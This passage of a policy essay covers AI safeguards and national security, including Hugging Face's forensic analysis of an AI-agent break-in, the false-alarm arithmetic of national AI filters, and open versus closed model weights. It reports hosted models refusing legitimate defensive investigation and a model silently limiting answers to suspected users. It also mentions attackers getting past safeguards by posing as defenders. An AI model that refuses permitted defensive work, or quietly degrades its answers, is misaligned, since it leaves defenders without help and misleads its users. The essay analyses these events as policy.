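Hugging Face then had to find out what the attacking agents had done. They had left more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. The team planned to use AI agents to go through the whole log, put the events in order, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending large amounts of real attack code to a model.

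The team first tried hosted models from leading American companies, but their guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face's first report did not name the models, but its fuller report at the end of July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which it said "refused a large part of that work". Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* says that OpenAI's models were blocked too, but the fuller report, as Forlini describes it, names only Anthropic's.

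The stricter filter that Anthropic had added two weeks earlier to get the June order lifted may have contributed to the refusals. Platformer draws a similar connection, saying that the administration had forced American companies to limit their models' cyber capabilities as a condition of release. But Fable 5's original filter already blocked requests to build exploits, and the Opus models, which the June order did not cover, also refused.

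The more basic difficulty is that an investigator and an attacker may send the same text. An investigator can explain who he is, but an attacker can falsely claim to be an investigator. The Reuters journalists Soni and Singh note that attackers in other recent breaches had tricked models by presenting the work as defensive.

A better classifier cannot solve this if its only input is the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider receives 1,000 requests containing real attack code, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers, and that nothing in the wording separates the two groups. A filter strict enough to block 90% of the attackers will also block about 90% of the defenders, or 855 of them. If the provider instead checks identities in advance, approving 80% of the defenders and mistakenly approving one of the 50 attackers, it can serve 760 defenders and one attacker. The other 190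 defenders still get no help, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

The shutdown of Fable 5 had a similar cause. In June, Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, just as its filters could not tell a victim from an intruder in July. Both safeguards shut out people they were not meant for because the operator did not know enough about who was asking.

### A Chinese model on American machines

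Hugging Face ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Some news reports overstated GLM-5.2's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that Hugging Face had used the model to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system detected the attack and GLM-5.2 analysed the log afterwards. The company does not say which model its monitoring used.

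Log analysis is also one of the safer tasks to give a foreign model, because investigators can check its conclusions against the original records. Letting the model repair systems by itself would have been riskier.

Other organisations may find this harder to copy. Hugging Face has the computers to run large models and staff who work with them daily, while a small hospital probably has neither. The best foreign models also may not always be available to download on release. When Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

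### How the providers responded

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. That helps with the next attack, but approval after a break-in comes too late for the investigation. When Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its blog post about the programme, and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

Hugging Face told the providers about its experience. It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model before an attack, one they can run themselves, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones.

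In June Sacks had defended an order that shut down a model because someone had bypassed its cyber safeguards. In July he took the defenders' side, saying that such safeguards had "impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks Chinese models perform. The two positions are hard to combine in one filter, because a filter that lets every investigator submit attack code will also let many attackers do so. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by Soni and Singh, suggested that companies keep their safeguards but control who gets which capabilities.

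Another team had the same problem as Hugging Face. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its requests for defensive security work, according to the newsletter essay *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Neither the essay nor the alliance gives a figure for how often filters block defenders.

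### How far the lessons reach

The Hugging Face break-in shows that foreign open models can help defenders and that filters on domestic models can hinder them, but it doesn't show how often either happens. Likewise, the repair of Fable 5 doesn't establish how often repairs succeed. Even if it were a fair sample of repairs, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%.

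Neither incident tested a national counter-AI system against a hostile state. The people who found the bypass in Fable 5 worked for an investor in Anthropic and reported it within days of the launch. A foreign intelligence service would have kept it secret and used it. Anthropic would then have had to notice the misuse in its own records, which it keeps for 30 days for this purpose. The government's order worked only because Anthropic was an American company that obeyed it, and the same letter from Lutnick to Z.ai would have had little chance of success.

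The agents at Hugging Face were capable, but they were looking for answers to a test and did not behave like a patient enemy. A member of the investigating team told Forlini that the agents only ever simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud systems. A state that wanted to do damage would have carried out those commands, and one that wanted to spy might have stayed hidden for months and altered the log that GLM-5.2 later analysed.

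No government filter or detector is known to have helped stop the attack. The company reported it to law enforcement but handled the defence itself, with help from outside specialists. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model the attackers had used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. The public found out five days later because OpenAI identified the model, which a hostile operator would have had no reason to do.

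## The costs: false alarms, computing, privacy and openness

The guardrails that blocked Hugging Face's investigators affected a handful of people with a good explanation. A filter on all of a country's AI traffic would wrongly flag far more, because harmful exchanges are so rare. As an invented example, suppose people in a country have a billion exchanges a day with AI models, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch 950 of the harmful exchanges. It would also flag about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms would be correct.

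The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are harmful. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of software that looks for made-up references in scientific papers, applies the same formula to a much easier case. When 2% of references are fake, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are real. Harmful exchanges in the national example are 20,000 times rarer than that. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million. Anthropic's newest system refuses about one real exchange in 2,000, which is roughly 500 times too many.

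A second filter helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it checks only the flagged exchanges, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. About 900 true alarms and 10,000 false ones remain, so one alarm in 12 is right, and the two filters together miss about 100 harmful exchanges a day. But two language models trained on similar examples will probably flag many of the same harmless exchanges, such as chemistry homework. If the second filter wrongly kept 20% of the false alarms, 200,000 would remain.

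### Reviewers, and the people they investigate

A company can let its filter block an exchange without anyone reading it. After a false alarm, the user has to rephrase the question or accept an answer from a weaker model. A state that wants to find the people behind harmful requests has to investigate, so it needs reviewers.

If each reviewer spends five minutes on an alarm and reviews alarms for six hours a day, 220 days a year, the two-filter system needs about 250 reviewers and the single filter needs about 23,000. At $100,000 a year per reviewer, the two-filter system would cost $25 million a year to staff and the single filter $2.3 billion. Five minutes is probably too short for a doubtful question about virology, which might need a virologist.

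Reviewers make mistakes too. If they clear 99% of the harmless exchanges, they still refer about 100 to the police or an intelligence agency every day, or 36,500 a year. Depending on the law, the people referred might lose an account, go on a watch list or get a visit from the police. These mistakes would fall mostly on chemists, security researchers, nurses who ask about overdoses, and crime novelists. The same person could set off the filter every week for the same innocent reason, and an investigator might take the fifth alarm as confirmation of the first four.

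A fair system would tell people that it had flagged them, give them a quick appeal to a human reviewer, and delete the records of those it cleared. Each of these steps needs more staff. Telling people also helps attackers, who learn which of their attempts failed.

### The price of filtering and the price of a model

The computing cost depends on what each exchange costs to run. If an exchange uses 1,000 tokens at $5 per million, it costs half a cent. A billion exchanges a day then cost $5 million, or about $1.8 billion a year, and the overheads that Anthropic measured would cost the following amounts.

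| Filter | Added computing | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | $430 million |
| Cascade of two classifiers | about 7% | $120 million |
| System with an activation probe, 2026 | about 1% | $18 million |

The middle figure is an estimate that assumes the cascade's saving over the older design would be the same here. It matters because a government gateway in front of a foreign service could not use a probe. Halving the price per token would halve all the costs in the table but not the reviewers' wages, and even the small team of 250 already costs more than the cheapest filter.

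Training a domestic frontier model costs much more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A country that began with a $1 billion run and matched that growth would spend about $9.2 billion on three annual models, excluding the cost of running them. Three years of filtering would cost between $54 million and $1.3 billion on the assumptions above. The country could not save much by training one model and stopping, because a counter-model no longer gives its owner a head start once it falls behind the attackers' models. A filter doesn't need a frontier model. The classifiers in Anthropic's trials were much smaller than the models they protected.

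Computing is also only part of what a government system costs. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) cites an official American audit of Einstein, the system that watches federal agencies' networks for intrusions. The auditors found in 2016 that the $5.7 billion system only partially met its objectives. Einstein covers the government's own networks, a far smaller job than filtering a whole country's conversations.

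### What the state would have to read

A filter has to process the text of an exchange to classify it. If the operator of a hosted model runs the filter, the user loses little extra privacy, because the operator already has the text. A state-run filter also gives the state access to the text, which encryption normally prevents.

A government could get round the encryption in a few ways. It could order operators to hand over the text, which works for those that obey. It could make every device trust a government certificate, so that the network could decrypt traffic and encrypt it again. Kazakhstan tried this in 2019, and Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers. Or it could require software on every phone and laptop that scans what people type before it is encrypted. Only this scanning would catch someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, and he could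 remove the scanner or buy a machine without one. The people with the most to hide would therefore be the most likely to escape, while everyone else would lose the privacy of their questions about health, marriage and debts.

Decrypted conversations would also be worth stealing. Chander describes the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including fingerprints and background checks, which affected more than 21 million people. The agency was repelling about 10 million attempted intrusions a month, but it had not protected the database with two-factor authentication. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a national filter would get the questions that the country's officials had asked a chatbot, sorted by how suspicious the filter had rated each question.

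### Trade, retaliation and speech

Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, uses the term "national security internet" for the border controls that governments are placing around data. Older firewalls, such as China's, kept foreign information out, while the newer ones keep data in, often by requiring that local companies with no exposure to foreign law hold it on local servers. He argues that these controls are expensive and easy to get around, because foreign spies can hack a domestic company, recruit its staff or buy data from a broker. He has taken sides in this debate, leading legal briefs against the law that required TikTok's sale or ban.

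His argument that walls don't work is about data leaving a country, so it doesn't directly apply to harmful answers coming in, but the side effects he describes would mostly be the same.

Excluding foreign providers weakens competition, so the remaining ones can charge more and may be less secure. China loosened its own rules on sending data abroad in 2023 and 2024, largely because they were hurting its economy. Other countries may also retaliate. After American orders against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China set up a list of "unreliable" foreign entities. In 2023, Apple lost nearly $200 billion in market value on reports, which Beijing denied, that Chinese officials could no longer take iPhones to work. A mid-sized country that blocked American or Chinese models would have much less to threaten in return.

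Controls can also push friendly countries away. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that gave 18 jurisdictions nearly unrestricted access to its advanced AI and required licences for most others, including Switzerland and Greece. Critics warned that those countries would turn to China for chips, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

Speech is the most serious of Chander's concerns. Under a draft agreement with TikTok, the US government would have approved the board of a new company that moderated what Americans saw. Agencies could have inspected its premises with little or no notice and demanded changes to its source code. TikTok's negotiators tried to add a clause barring officials from demanding changes to the recommendations merely because they disliked the content. The agreement never satisfied Congress, but a national filter would need similar powers over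 chatbots. Anthropic's method makes those powers easy to abuse, since the company can cover a new threat by editing a list of written rules. A minister could add a political topic the same way, and users would see only a refusal.

Courts in some countries may not allow this. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Chander quotes Justice Brennan, who answered the argument that the other side censors too by saying that this "can never justify emulating the practice of restrictive régimes".

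### The case for openness

A country that wants to avoid these drawbacks could leave models open and accept some misuse. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model and test it for faults that its developer missed or kept quiet about. A small company can adapt the model to its trade without negotiating with a foreign supplier, and a hospital can run it on site so that patients' records stay in the building. Nobody can switch off a copy that is already running, and this argument for openness became much stronger after the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's two best models.

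A European Commission study found that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that its economic impact was €65–95 billion. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the study but admit there is little direct evidence on what open-weight AI contributes. Comparing open-weight AI with ordinary software is reasonable for a model that summarises documents, but the comparison is weaker for the most capable models, because ordinary software rarely gives its users a dangerous new skill.

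Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included governments and technology companies, makes the defenders' case in an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models and ignore any regulation, but that policymakers can still affect whether defenders have such models too. He argues that attack and defence begin with the same steps, so a rule that blocks one blocks the other. In his view, restrictions can at most delay determined attackers, and may leave defenders behind. He also objects to Europe's rule that chatbots must disclose what they are, because defenders could use undisclosed ones to waste an attacker's time.

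Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber planner at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. He would give strong models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also get access. Companies already accept a similar risk when they pay outsiders to look for flaws in their products. He also argues that restrictions damage trust. Two days before the June order, Anthropic had apologised because Fable 5 was silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the company's technology. Ferren argues that allies will not build on a model that its maker can quietly weaken or that Washington can withdraw without warning.

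Both arguments are about cyber security, where they are strongest because a defender can use the same model to find and patch flaws. They are weaker in biology, because if an open model helped someone make a pathogen, giving hospitals the same model would not produce a vaccine within a week. Williamson also emphasises sophisticated attackers and leaves out unskilled ones, whom restrictions may stop altogether. Delaying an attack has some value too, when defenders use the time to repair their systems.

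### The case for restriction

The strongest argument for restricting a model is that release cannot be undone, whereas a government that wrongly holds a model back can still release it the next year. Suppose six months of extra testing costs the economy $1 billion in lost benefits, and release without it could lead to a $200 billion disaster. The delay is worth it if testing has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody knows the real probability, which is a large part of why the two sides disagree.

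Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because with little testing before release, people might learn that a model was too dangerous only after someone had misused it. Licence terms don't help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and standard tests may not detect the damage.

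The case for keeping weights closed is weaker for a country worried about foreign models, because it can restrict only its own developers. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk and kept the weights closed. Within weeks DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues, though they concede that those benchmarks don't measure the same risk. Keeping weights closed can deny attackers something if the country leads the field, but almost nothing if it is a year behind.

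The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* tries to combine the two positions. The centre, a Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues also work, proposes restrictions on releasing models that increase with risk. Anyone could publish weights with few restrictions below a certain level of risk. Above it, developers would need stronger evidence of safety as the risk rose, and government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds. The riskiest models that are still useful to science would go only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share patient data, or would stay in a controlled environment where people could use them without copying them.

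The centre also wants Europe to prepare for misuse of models it does not control, by monitoring AI incidents, sharing threat intelligence across borders and helping small firms and infrastructure operators defend themselves. It would direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion a year in public purchasing to European open-weight developers, without forcing agencies to buy open models that are clearly worse. It suggests guarding the specialised data needed to retrain a model for a dangerous task, which may be harder to obtain than the model.

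For Europe today, the preparation looks more useful than the grades. The centre says that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, so if a Mistral model were held back, attackers could still download most of the same capabilities from China. The grades would matter more if China adopted something similar or if Europe caught up.

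### What a mid-sized country can afford

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the EU has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing, compared with about 75% in the United States. Individual countries are far more exposed. The University of Oxford reports that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The rest could become unusable if foreign companies or their governments restricted access.

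*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels partner, concludes that control of everything from minerals and chips to models and applications is "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. The public budgets it lists suggest the same, since none would cover the three annual training runs in the earlier estimate. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million. Singapore began its project for South-East Asian languages with about $52 million, and did not intend the models to rival the frontier. Brazil plans to spend about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) by 2028 on its whole national AI programme.

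They recommend "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each level, find a second supplier where it can, and write contracts and technical standards that let it switch. Countries that can't afford frontier training would adapt open-weight models and build their own capacity to test models made elsewhere. This seems realistic, though Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would remain the suppliers, all donate to Brookings.

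The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski want Britain to run frontier models on local machines, so that a foreign government cannot switch them off, and to negotiate access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Running the models locally depends on the developers, who may not want to put their most valuable weights in another country's data centres. Open models are the obvious fallback, but the paper points out that if the United States restricted Chinese models and asked its allies to do the same, a country's main supply and its fallback would both depend on the American government.

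Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. Documented AI-assisted attacks have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network for about £65 an attempt. At that price an attacker can try thousands of networks, and changing default passwords stops many of those attempts whichever model the attacker uses. This advice may not hold for long, because it assumes that AI does not yet find new ways into networks with basic security.

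### A few control points or all traffic

A country could also spend its money on screening at a few narrow control points, such as DNA suppliers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and that their software detects 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Fewer than one in a thousand alarms would be right, the same share as for the single national filter at the start of this section, but there would be far fewer alarms to check, about 10,000 a year.

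| | All AI exchanges, one filter | All AI exchanges, two filters | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 1 million | 10,000 | 27 |
| Time for each review | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 23,000 | 250 | 30 |
| What they read | Private conversations | Private conversations | Orders the supplier already has |
| Main way round it | A downloaded model | A downloaded model | A supplier that doesn't screen |

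Thirty specialists could spend half a day on each doubtful order, calling the customer and checking that the laboratory exists. A biologist flagged by mistake would get a phone call and a late delivery. The state doesn't have to decrypt anything, and no foreign government has much reason to retaliate. Even with a 95% detection rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 dangerous orders gets through. But with so few alarms, suppliers could lower the threshold and catch more. If they accepted a false positive rate of 5%, they would need about 150 reviewers, while the same rate on all AI exchanges would produce 50 million false alarms a day.

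Banks and mail services have similar advantages, since they already inspect payments and messages and their customers expect it. Persuasion and bad advice have no such control point, so the state could filter them only by reading the conversations themselves.
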